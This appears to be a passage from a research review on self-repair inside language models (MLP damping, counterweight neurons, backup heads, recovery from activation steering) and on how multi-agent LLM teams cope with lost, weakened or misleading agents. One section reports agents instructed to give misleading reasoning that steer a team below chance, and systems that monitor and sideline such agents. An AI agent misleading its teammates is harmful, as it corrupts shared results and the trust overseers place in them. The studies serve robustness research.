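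Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the unsuitable ones. For example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the "202" in "1,808,202", and the next might remove the first two. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis and say they did not test it directly.

Their main evidence comes from how a layer responds to small changes in its input. They examined the fifty directions that carried the most of the previous layer's output. The next layer cancelled many of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half, which seemed to show that the cancellation was selective.

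Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied sixteen models by removing the previous layer's output, v, from the next MLP's input and comparing what the MLP wrote with and without it. This let them split what the next layer writes along v into three parts, each measured as a fraction of v's size:

output along v = A + C − D

Here A is the contribution from attention, and C is what the MLP writes along v even when v is missing from its input. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along v because v is present. The two layers oppose each other when D is larger than A and C combined.

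In Qwen2.5-0.5B, C is about 0.21 and D is about 0.34. With v present, the MLP contributes 0.21 − 0.34 = −0.13, which opposes the previous layer's output. Removing v removes the damping, so the MLP contributes +0.21, in the same direction as the previous layer's output.

Patrawala and colleagues had observed a similar reversal. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer boosted the missing contribution, which they compared to self-repair. The decomposition suggests that the MLP writes at least part of this boost even when nothing is removed, and that damping normally hides it.

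Most of the damping comes from neurons that don't switch off completely. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a gate that controls how much of its input gets through. The usual activation functions, SiLU and GELU, give slightly negative values rather than zero when the gate is closed, so the neuron passes on a small negative multiple of its input.

Many of these neurons write to roughly the same direction they read from. They strengthen that direction when the gate is open and subtract a little of it when the gate is closed. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. The subtractions add up across thousands of neurons and weaken the average direction in the stream.

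This damping is not specific to the previous layer's mistakes. In all ten gated models, the next MLP damped the previous layer's output slightly less than it damped that layer's output from a different token. Patrawala and colleagues had taken a pattern of cancelled and strengthened directions as evidence of selection, but the same pattern appeared with output from another token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not test individual features, so some selection may still occur at that level.

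One experiment tested whether closed gates cause neighbouring layers to oppose each other by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The damping fell from 0.336 to almost zero. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to 0.02, so on average the layers no longer opposed each other. A control model that received the same training with its activation function unchanged kept both the damping and the opposition.

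The altered model became somewhat worse at predicting text, but general damage is unlikely to explain the result. In a separate test on ten models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan switched off random neurons whose gates were open. This made the models' predictions worse but hardly changed the damping.

D indicates how much damping an ablation can remove. If D is 0.3, ablating a layer makes the next MLP write more in the direction of the missing output, by 0.3 times that output's size. Later MLPs also damp the layer's output, so ablating it can affect them too.

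Ablating a layer could release damping even in models whose neighbouring layers reinforce each other overall, such as GPT-2. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found damping there too. It comes from active neurons whose output points against their input, and other contributions outweigh it. Some models, including OPT-1.3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), have no damping in the layers examined.

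Nobody has measured how many logits of self-repair come from this damping. Dam and Gopalakrishnan focused on layers between about one eighth and five eighths of the way through each model, but the clearest self-repair of single heads occurs in later layers. Some of the restored output may also have no effect on the next token.

Damping is also a less dependable source of repair than copy suppression. Copy suppression lowers the score of a particular predicted token, so removing the suppression raises that score. Damping holds only on average across directions, and gated MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of individual directions. If an ablated layer was writing in one of those directions, the next MLP would add less of it after the ablation, making the loss worse.

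## Does the network respond to the loss, or was the compensation already at work?

Copy suppression and damping both operate in the intact model, so they can produce self-repair without any part of the network detecting that something is missing. Backup heads look different, because they raise the right answer's score more after an ablation than before it. McGrath and colleagues describe language models as having "actively self-repairing computations", in which one layer takes over from another. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that a fixed coupling already links the ablated component to the one that compensates, and that the ablation only exposes it.

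### Why one ablation can't settle the question

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy network whose output is x + f, where x is a component that normally copies the input u, and f is what a later component adds. In their self-repairing version, f is 0 when x equals u, and f is u otherwise. If u is 1 and an experimenter sets x to 0, f changes from 0 to 1 and the output stays at 1.

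A function without any switch, f = u − x, gives the same result. It also adds 0 in the intact network and 1 after the ablation. The two functions differ only when x is weakened without being removed:

| Value of x | Switch adds | u − x adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation gives only the top and bottom rows. Researchers have to weaken a component's signal in steps to tell the two accounts apart.

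### Turning a signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models classified short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The researchers kept only pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

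They intervened on the one or two core neurons that carry more than half of each model's verdict. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither verdict. While the model reads the true statement, the experimenter sets the neuron to:

activation = 4 + 2λ

The dose is λ. At λ = +1, the neuron has its normal value of 6. At 0, it is at the midpoint and carries no signal about the verdict. At −1, it has the value it takes on the false statement, so the signal is reversed. For any λ from −1 to +1, the neuron stays between two values it takes on ordinary text.

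At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict. Most of these units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were directions within attention heads or MLPs. To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, taken from a run with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the unit was lowering that preference.

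They found that a unit's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

The first term, own, is what the unit contributes when the core signal is neutral, using information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ gives the strength and direction of the unit's coupling to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay. Its contribution falls with the core's signal, which adds to the damage.

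For one neuron in Mistral's last layer, own and γ are both close to −0.4. The line then gives these contributions:

| Dose λ | Calculation | Contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.4 − 0.4 | −0.8 |
| +0.5 | −0.4 − 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 (neutral) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 + 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.4 + 0.4 | 0 |

When the core's signal goes from intact to neutral, this neuron's contribution rises by 0.4 logits. Someone comparing only those two states would call the rise compensation, even though the neuron's contribution still counts against the right verdict. If the neuron were a switch, its contribution would stay near −0.8 over part of the signal's range and then jump.

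### How well the line holds

The core could influence 81 of the units that Ahmad and colleagues examined. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero.

| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

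A reliable slope shows that a unit responds to the core, but an on/off response would also produce one. The last column gives the evidence that the response is gradual. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1 before running the experiment at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied.

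However, other smooth shapes fitted the new doses better. Joining the neighbouring measurements reduced the squared error to about a quarter of the straight line's, and a slightly curved line reduced it to about a sixth. The results support a gradual, nearly linear response and count against a sharp switch at one dose.

They are weaker evidence about individual statements, because each measurement averages over hundreds of pairs. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still change smoothly.

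The linear relationship also fails outside the natural range. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core past full reversal, the response levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines. The slope can also depend on other components. In models with two core neurons, small doses to both at once moved the later units by more than the sum of their separate effects.

These results come from one true-or-false task, measured only at the position where the model gives its answer. Ahmad and colleagues also selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

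Some of their evidence for an existing coupling comes from the stored weights alone, with no change to the core. They compared the direction each core neuron writes to with the directions later units read from. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The match can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with the unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as it does with the slope, so it isn't a clean measure of the coupling. Still, it links the response to the trained weights. The versions of these models before instruction tuning responded the same way, so the coupling must come from the original training on text.

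### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

If this account is right, the ablation method causes part of the noise in self-repair. Mean ablation of a core neuron gives a dose of about 0 on average. But when the neuron's values on the two statements are close together, even a small shift is a large dose. In the true-or-false task, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1, far outside the range where the line fits.

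Resampling from the same task is more erratic. A substitute from another true statement gives a dose near +1 and removes almost nothing, while one from a false statement gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. The Mistral neuron in the example would show no compensation in the first case and 0.8 logits of compensation in the second, although its coupling is the same.

Rushing and Nanda concluded from the variation between tokens that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Uncontrolled doses could explain some of that variation. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary text, where the opposite of a head's signal is much harder to define.

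### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They took 300 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and varied the signal from the two name movers in layer 9. Ten of the heads that earlier work linked to the task are in later layers, where this signal can reach them.

Seven of the ten heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppressing head in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five backup name movers had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The seventh was the third name mover, also in layer 10. It became more important as the other two name movers lost their signal, as a backup does, so name movers and backups are not sharply separate groups.

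Two of the remaining heads, both backups, barely responded. The last one, the copy-suppressing head in layer 11, had a curved response. It receives the name movers' signal largely through the layer-10 head, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled both the layer-10 head and the name movers, the layer-11 head's response became nearly straight.

Ten heads are a small sample, and the result depends heavily on the intact run. Without that run, two of the ten heads no longer have reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8, which the signal cannot reach, appears to have one. Two heads with steeper slopes than most would probably pass a stricter test, but the count of seven could change.

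### Can a dormant backup be a counterweight?

A component can be both dormant and a counterweight, because "dormant" describes how much it contributes in the intact model and "counterweight" describes how that contribution changes as another signal falls. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral, for example, has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the intact model the two nearly cancel, and the neuron contributes 0.002 logits. It contributes 0.095 with the core neutral and 0.188 with the core reversed. An ablation would make this neuron look like a dormant part that had switched on, but its response fairly closely follows the line given by its own term and slope.

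The backup name movers are already partly active in the intact model, where they supply more than a fifth of the lead of "Mary". This is also compatible with a negative slope, because a counterweight can oppose the right answer, support it or have no net effect before the ablation, depending on its own term. We can't tell how much of the backups' growth after a full ablation the slopes explain, because Gong and colleagues measured that growth with a different intervention and a different metric.

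The two accounts contradict each other only for a component whose contribution stays flat as the signal weakens, then rises once the signal is nearly gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and acknowledge that their results don't rule it out. They show that many of the components that appear to compensate after an ablation already respond to small changes in the signal, but not that all of them do.

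A model's weights don't change while it runs, so every component computes the same function of its input before and after an ablation. Even gating, then, wouldn't mean that the network had reorganised itself. The dispute is about the shape of that function, particularly whether some components are especially sensitive to missing signals. For the components measured so far, the evidence favours gradual couplings.

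### Why would a network have such couplings?

The dose experiment shows what the couplings do, but not why training produces them. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Dropout isn't a necessary cause, since Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair without it. Another explanation, that accidental failures during training favour robust networks, is still conjecture, and there is less need for it if the couplings are useful in normal operation, as copy suppression is. Rushing and Nanda discuss the other two, that self-repair results from iterative inference and that it is a by-product of unnatural activations.

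Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and many layers each reduce its remaining error. In the name task, an early component would write a signal that a name is needed. The first capable head would copy the name and write a second signal that the name has been supplied, which would reduce copying by later heads. If an experimenter ablated the first head, only the signal that a name is needed would remain in the stream, and a later head would copy the name.

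The behaviour of the backups fits this well, since they also copy names in other kinds of text and can do so here when given the earlier stream. Rushing and Nanda found further support in heads that contribute less when their input already contains their own output. They added a head's output from one run to its input in a second run. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount they added.

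Other heads did the opposite and contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed both effects. The iterative inference hypothesis also doesn't easily explain operations that need several specialised heads in sequence. In the name task, certain heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and the model doesn't seem to have copies of this sequence at many depths. Rushing and Nanda therefore expect the hypothesis to describe only some heads.

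Where iterative inference does apply, it is compatible with counterweights, because a later head that contributes less as more of the job is done has a negative slope. The weights of the later heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Ahmad and colleagues found that the slopes were steepest for heads whose queries, which determine where a head attends, were most closely aligned with the name movers' output. The parts that determine what a head copies showed no such relation. This pattern would be expected if the name movers' output mainly affects where later heads attend, but ten heads are too few to establish that.

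Self-repair may be a by-product of ablation, which can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation alone could restore part of the output, which led them to drop their initial assumption that self-repair was purposeful. They suspect that other cases of self-repair are also side effects of the intervention.

The dose results are hard to attribute to a breakdown under extreme conditions. Ahmad and colleagues kept each core neuron between two of its ordinary values, and compensation still appeared, growing smoothly from small changes. The state of the whole network was somewhat unnatural, though, since one neuron carried a signal that didn't match the statement.

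No single explanation covers all the mechanisms. Compensation through normalisation needs no special purpose to explain it, copy suppression is useful apart from self-repair, and iterative inference is the most plausible explanation for the backup heads. Accidental failures could have strengthened any of these mechanisms, but there is no evidence so far that they did.

### A model that restarts its own answer

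Language models can also recover in a way that looks much more like detecting and correcting an error. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024, to explain everyday and technical subjects. While it wrote, they used activation steering to push it off topic, adding a direction for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token.

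In one case, the question was how to calculate probability, and the steering pushed the model towards the topic of body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. A second model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries are rare. The model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered responses. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time, but they also differ from Llama-3.3-70B in training and, in some cases, in architecture. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses responses that drift back to the topic without one.

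To look for the parts of the model involved, McKenzie and colleagues compared its activity on questions paired with their proper answers and with answers to something else. They found 26 internal features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero cut repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, while ablating random features produced no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to the repeated attempts, but most of these still occur without them. Only about half of the features were more active on mismatched answers, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text.

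Self-repair takes place while the model computes a single token, before anything has gone wrong in the text. A restart comes later, after the model has written something off topic and taken it in again as input, and that text seems to be the main trigger. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The model therefore doesn't need to detect interference with its activations in order to restart. The steered model tried to correct itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded.

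Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text too incoherent to recover. A counterweight's contribution, by contrast, changes steadily with steering strength.

Making restarts more common is also easy. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed, so it is evidently easier to teach a model to produce the words of a correction than to recover.

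The recovery after a restart is harder to explain than the restart itself. Once a model has written a few sentences on topic, it tends to continue that way, which alone could explain the better second attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the steered model an on-topic beginning of the same length as its own corrected text. Its answers improved, but the improvement after its own restarts was 2.1 times as large. They estimate that the recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the quality of the corrected answers, and the source of the other half is unknown.

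## What happens when an agent is removed from a multi-agent system?

Researchers found self-repair in networks by comparing them before and after ablation. They can do the same for a team of agents by saving and reading the agents' messages. But studies of agent teams mostly report the final score before and after a change, and sometimes the cost. The scores show how much a team loses, but rarely what the remaining agents did differently.

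The effect of removing an agent varies widely. Some teams do better with fewer agents, while one software-writing team's score fell from 71% to 7% when agents stopped working during a run. The result depends on what the missing agent did, what took its place and whether the designers had prepared for the loss.

### Giving one role to a weaker model

Many teams work as a chain of specialists. *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes InteractGen, a team of this kind for service robots. A Perceiver reports on the surroundings, a Planner breaks a request into steps, and an Assigner gives each step to a robot or a person. A Validator checks the assignments before anything moves, and a Manager reviews the outcome. Without the Planner, the Assigner has nothing to assign, so the effect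 of removing the Planner would again depend on what replaced it.

One way around this problem is to keep the role but give it to a weaker model. Fu, Song and Gao (2026) did this in *NetAgent* with a team of three agents that analyses network traffic. The decision maker chooses what to investigate and draws the conclusion, the planner works out the steps, and the executor writes and runs the code. All three normally use GPT-5.5. Fu and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in one role at a time. They then measured the team's F1 on detecting web attacks, a score that is high only if the system catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

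| Role given to the weaker model | F1 (%) | Code generated | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Executor | 99.89 | 4.9× | 1.1× |
| Planner | 91.73 | 3.7× | 0.8× |
| Decision maker | 82.41 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| All three | 77.45 | 5.2× | 0.7× |

With the weaker executor, F1 fell by only 0.06 points, but the team generated 4.9 times as much code to reach that score. The score alone therefore understates how much the executor's model matters.

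Fu and colleagues attribute this to how the system runs code and recovers from failures. When code fails, the executor receives the error message and tries again, and the system reruns only the affected steps. In robustness tests, 88% of the executor's code snippets ran on the first attempt, and one round of repair raised this to over 99%. The weaker executor probably made more mistakes and corrected most of them in the same way. If so, the weakened agent did most of the extra work itself, and the other two agents did little to compensate.

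However, extra effort doesn't guarantee recovery. With the weaker planner, the team generated 3.7 times as much code and still lost 8.22 points. Faulty code usually produces an error message, but code that follows a bad plan can run without errors. The weaker decision maker caused the largest loss of any single role, 17.54 points, with almost no increase in code. The decision maker draws the final conclusion, so no later agent can correct its mistakes.

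These results come from a single task, and the volume of code is only a rough measure of effort. We can't tell from it how much of the code consisted of retries, or how much time and money they took. Still, the standard team and the one with the weaker executor differed in code volume, even though their scores were nearly identical.

### Pruning agents and messages

Every message in a team uses tokens, so developers have looked for agents and messages that a team can do without. AgentPrune keeps all the agents but removes some of the message links between them. AgentDropout can remove agents as well. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with an unpruned team and with the paper's own system, AgentRevive, which can suspend an agent and bring it back later.

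The table gives some of their results for Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K contains math word problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The average also includes three other tests.

| System | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 53.59 | 70.23 | 53.33 | 58.57 |
| Unpruned team | 60.13 | 71.48 | 49.17 | 60.65 |
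| AgentPrune | 60.78 | 71.02 | 51.67 | 61.98 |
| AgentDropout | 62.75 | 73.13 | 55.84 | 63.87 |
| AgentRevive | 64.30 | 75.81 | 58.15 | 66.20 |

Pruning improved the average score. We don't need compensation to explain this. The unpruned team scored only about 2 points higher than one model working alone, so removing part of the team couldn't lower the score much. On the programming test, the unpruned team did worse than the single model. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to inefficient communication and to errors that spread from agent to agent. If so, removing messages can help even without compensation.

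The results for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, follow the same pattern. One model alone averaged 85.17, the unpruned team 87.03 and AgentDropout 88.75.

The pruned teams reached their scores without doing more work during the run, unlike the team with the weaker executor. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B, AgentDropout used 1.53 million tokens, 23% fewer than the unpruned team. But some of the work had only moved to an earlier stage, because learning what to prune took 15.2 hours of GPU time.

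That learning also makes pruning a poor guide to what happens when a team loses an agent by accident. The methods search for removals that do little harm, and they also adjust the remaining connections. A team that can spare the agents chosen this way may not be able to spare others. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AgentRevive's learned policy with random changes to the agents' states, its score on GSM8K fell from 75.81 to 69.85, slightly below that of the unpruned team.

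Zhang and colleagues designed AgentRevive for what they call "zombie" agents, which go wrong temporarily but could be useful again in a later round. In each round, a small neural network marks every agent as active, on standby or terminated. An agent on standby stops writing new answers, but the others still receive a summary of its last one, so standby is milder than a knockout.

The network learns to suspend agents whose messages differ strongly from the average message of the active agents. It tends to reactivate an agent when the messages that agent receives become more consistent. This treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability, so an agent that was right when the majority was wrong would also look unreliable.

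AgentRevive scored 2.33 points higher than AgentDropout on average with Llama-3-8B, and 1.40 points higher with DeepSeek-V3. It is unclear how much of these gains came from agents that returned, because the two systems also differ in other ways and none of the reduced versions in the main comparison kept standby but prevented agents from returning.

### Losing agents without a replacement

Accidental failures can affect any agent, including those whose loss harms the system. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) simulated such failures by terminating agents at random during a run. They compared several existing systems with their own, MA-Mesh, which replaces agents that fail. Every system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The table shows the percentage of software tasks that each system completed, with and without terminations.

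| System | Desktop programs, intact | Desktop programs, agents terminated | Web applications, intact | Web applications, agents terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 66.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| C+I | 68.1 | 4.5 | 45.3 | 5.7 |
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 42.1 | 4.8 |
| RTADev | 66.3 | 21.9 | 40.2 | 12.7 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 20.5 |
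| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 54.0 |

The single model scored zero because terminating it ended the run. Most of the teams without replacements also lost more than half of their accuracy. C+I is designed to cope with faulty agents by adding an inspector and a challenger, which find and correct errors in other agents' messages. It still completed 47.4% of the desktop tasks when Lee and colleagues corrupted messages, but only 4.5% when they terminated agents, presumably because a terminated agent sends no message to correct.

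EvoMAC did best among the systems without replacements, keeping about two thirds of its accuracy on desktop programs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other agents in a team can partly compensate for a lost one. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but also two others. The tasks that EvoMAC still completed may not have needed the lost agent's work, or the random terminations may not have removed the most important agents.

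The results for debate are more surprising. LLM-Debate's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 66.5% to 26.8% when agents were terminated, even though several agents answer the same question and discuss their answers, which should give the team plenty of redundancy. Majority voting among independent agents would normally lose much less accuracy unless most of them were removed. Debate may have lost more because the program running it needed a reply from every agent before it could continue. Having several agents that can each do the whole job protects a system only if the rest of it can run when some are missing.

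### Losing agents with designed failover

The terminations barely affected MA-Mesh because it has built-in failover. Each agent has a separate monitor, called a proxy. If the agent doesn't respond in time, its proxy calls on a meta-agent, which creates a new agent for the same role. The proxies also review other agents' work and send it back if it is inadequate. An agent that keeps failing these reviews is also replaced.

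The surviving agents therefore don't need to take over any work. This may be why MA-Mesh did about equally well at termination rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, completing 66.3%, 68.6% and 68.4% of the desktop tasks. RTADev, which has no such replacements, fell from 21.0% to 14.1% and then to 9.7%.

Lee and colleagues also added their failover and review system to two existing teams, MetaGPT and RTADev. This gives a closer comparison because the teams' way of working stayed the same. When agents were terminated, MetaGPT's accuracy on the desktop tasks rose from 7.4% without the system to 66.9% with it, not far below the 70.5% it achieved when intact. RTADev's rose from 21.9% to 62.1%. Most of this recovery must come from the added mechanisms, since the original teams recovered little on their own.

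Lee and colleagues removed failover and review from MA-Mesh, separately and together, to find out which mechanism mattered. They tested each version on web applications, both in normal operation and with a combination of terminated agents, corrupted instructions and corrupted messages.

| Version of MA-Mesh | Accuracy without faults (%) | Accuracy with combined faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.68 | 49.76 |
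| Without review | 49.89 | 17.57 |
| Without failover | 52.50 | 4.13 |
| Without either | 46.06 | 0.00 |

Removing failover lowered performance by about 7 points in normal operation and 46 points under combined faults. An experimenter who tested only normal operation would have badly underestimated failover's importance. Failover and review also depend on each other. Without review, the system can miss an agent that produces bad work, though it still detects one that stops responding. Without failover, it can find the bad work but can't replace the agent responsible.

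Failover depends on the proxies and the meta-agent, which Lee and colleagues assume never fail, so their experiments don't test what happens when the repair mechanism breaks down. The proxies account for $0.055 of MA-Mesh's average API cost of $0.170, or about a third. Lee and colleagues don't report separate costs for runs with and without faults, so the cost of an individual recovery is unknown.

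### Handing over unfinished work

A team can also recover by passing a lost agent's work to one of the survivors. In *DRAMA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated household where agents find and move objects. Their system gives every task a ranked list of agents. The first agent does the task, while the next one watches it for signs of failure and takes over if needed.

Zhao and colleagues first compared DRAMA with five other systems in their original form, which had no way to hand over tasks. When agents left, DRAMA finished the job, but the other five systems failed because no remaining agent picked up the unfinished work.

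They then gave every system the final goal and an up-to-date account of progress. This brought success rates to a similarly high level, so they could compare the number of steps each team needed. In the table, the team either has four agents throughout or loses one at a fixed point in its progress.

| System | Steps with four agents | Steps after losing one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 55.0 | 61.8 | 13% |
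| AgentVerse with fixed assignments | 52.7 | 60.6 | 15% |
| ProAgent | 51.6 | 59.8 | 16% |
| MCTS | 77.3 | 88.8 | 15% |
| DRAMA | 50.2 | 57.2 | 14% |
| DRAMA without ranked backups | 53.4 | 60.9 | 14% |

Once the other systems had information about what remained to be done, losing an agent slowed them by 13% to 16% instead of stopping them. Success therefore depended largely on this information. If the remaining agents have access to the goal and the progress so far, they can pick up unfinished tasks during their normal work.

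The ranked backups also helped less than the first test might suggest. Losing an agent slowed DRAMA by 14% with or without them, although DRAMA without backups needed more steps both before and after the loss was introduced. The backups' clearest benefit after a loss was better coordination. Two or more agents did the same thing to the same object in 2.6% of steps with backups and 4.4% without them.

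Here again, a record of completed tasks would show no damage, although the remaining agents needed about seven more steps to finish. Zhao and colleagues also ran DRAMA with three agents from the start, which took 60.0 steps. The team that lost its fourth agent partway through took 57.2, between the figures for three and four agents. We would expect roughly this result if the remaining agents worked at their usual pace but had more to do.

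The choice of tasks can also make recovery look easier than it is. Sun and colleagues treat people as members of their robot team, and in 1,000 of their test tasks, someone the team needs may be unavailable. The planner doesn't know this in advance and must find another solution after its first attempt fails. But the researchers made only replaceable people unavailable, so success shows that a team can find an alternative, not how it would cope with losing someone irreplaceable.

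### Agents that give misleading answers

A faulty agent that keeps sending messages can do more damage than one that is removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested this by instructing some members of a five-agent team to reason misleadingly. Their system, RAPS, is designed to identify and avoid unreliable agents. The table shows MMLU accuracy for some of the systems they compared.

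| System | No misleading agents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.3 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
| LLM-Debate | 85.0 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 30.7 |
| G-Designer | 86.3 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| RAPS without reputation | 86.9 | 83.7 | 69.3 | 33.3 |
| RAPS | 88.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. With three misleading agents, G-Designer scored only 15%, which means that the agents were steering the team towards wrong answers. Losing three agents' knowledge could hardly push the score below chance by itself. This steering resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson found in networks.

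The faulty agent's position matters as well. Puppeteer, another system in the comparison, has a central controller that directs the other agents. Misleading instructions to one ordinary agent lowered the system's accuracy from 84.3% to 77.8%, while the same kind of instructions to the controller lowered it to 13.7%.

In RAPS, each agent checks the messages it receives for errors and keeps a running estimate of how reliable every other agent is. It can also ask other agents about their experience. The system then routes messages away from agents with poor reputations. When three of five agents were misleading, RAPS still reached 83.0%.

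This recovery may be less remarkable than it looks for a team with only two honest members, because one model working alone and told to reason step by step also scored 83.0% on the same test. Once RAPS had shut out the misleading agents, either of the honest ones could probably have reached that score without changing how it worked. The reputation system removed a harmful influence, and slack could account for the rest of the recovery.

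Like failover in MA-Mesh, the reputation system looks unimportant while everything is working. Removing it lowered performance by 1.3 points when all five agents were honest and by 49.7 points when three were misleading.

### Shocks to a shared resource

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared how groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents coped with an outside disruption, the loss of part of a shared resource. It also tested whether communication helps a group withstand such a disruption. These aren't knockouts, because no group lost a member.

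The players gathered apples from six trees. Apples grew back as long as some remained on the tree, but a tree disappeared for good once someone took its last apple. A bot that harvested without restraint was present throughout. In nine scenarios of increasing severity, the researchers removed apples at random on one to three occasions, sparing trees that had only one left. They calculated a resilience score from the number of apples and trees, how equally the players shared the harvest, and how often each player obtained apples. A score of 1 means the group did as well as a baseline without the sudden losses.

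People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, and being able to communicate made only a modest difference to people but mattered more to the agents. The agents' resilience fell sharply in harder scenarios when they couldn't communicate, but when they could, they kept high scores in several intermediate scenarios and did badly mainly when losses were both frequent and severe. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap between people and agents may be different for current models.

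Explicit agreements were rare in both kinds of group. Most messages shared information about the surroundings, and the GPT-4 agents described their plans more often than people did. Communication can apparently make a group more resilient without much negotiation, although the message counts don't show which messages changed anyone's behaviour.

A high resilience score doesn't necessarily mean a group responded to the disruption. Apples grow back by themselves, so a group that always leaves some on each tree can recover by continuing as before. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people tended to leave the last apple, while the GPT-4 agents usually used up the trees. In a later experiment that ran for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, the human groups still preserved about 60% of the trees. The researchers didn't run it with GPT-4 agents, because those groups had run out of apples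 within 250 steps in the original version.

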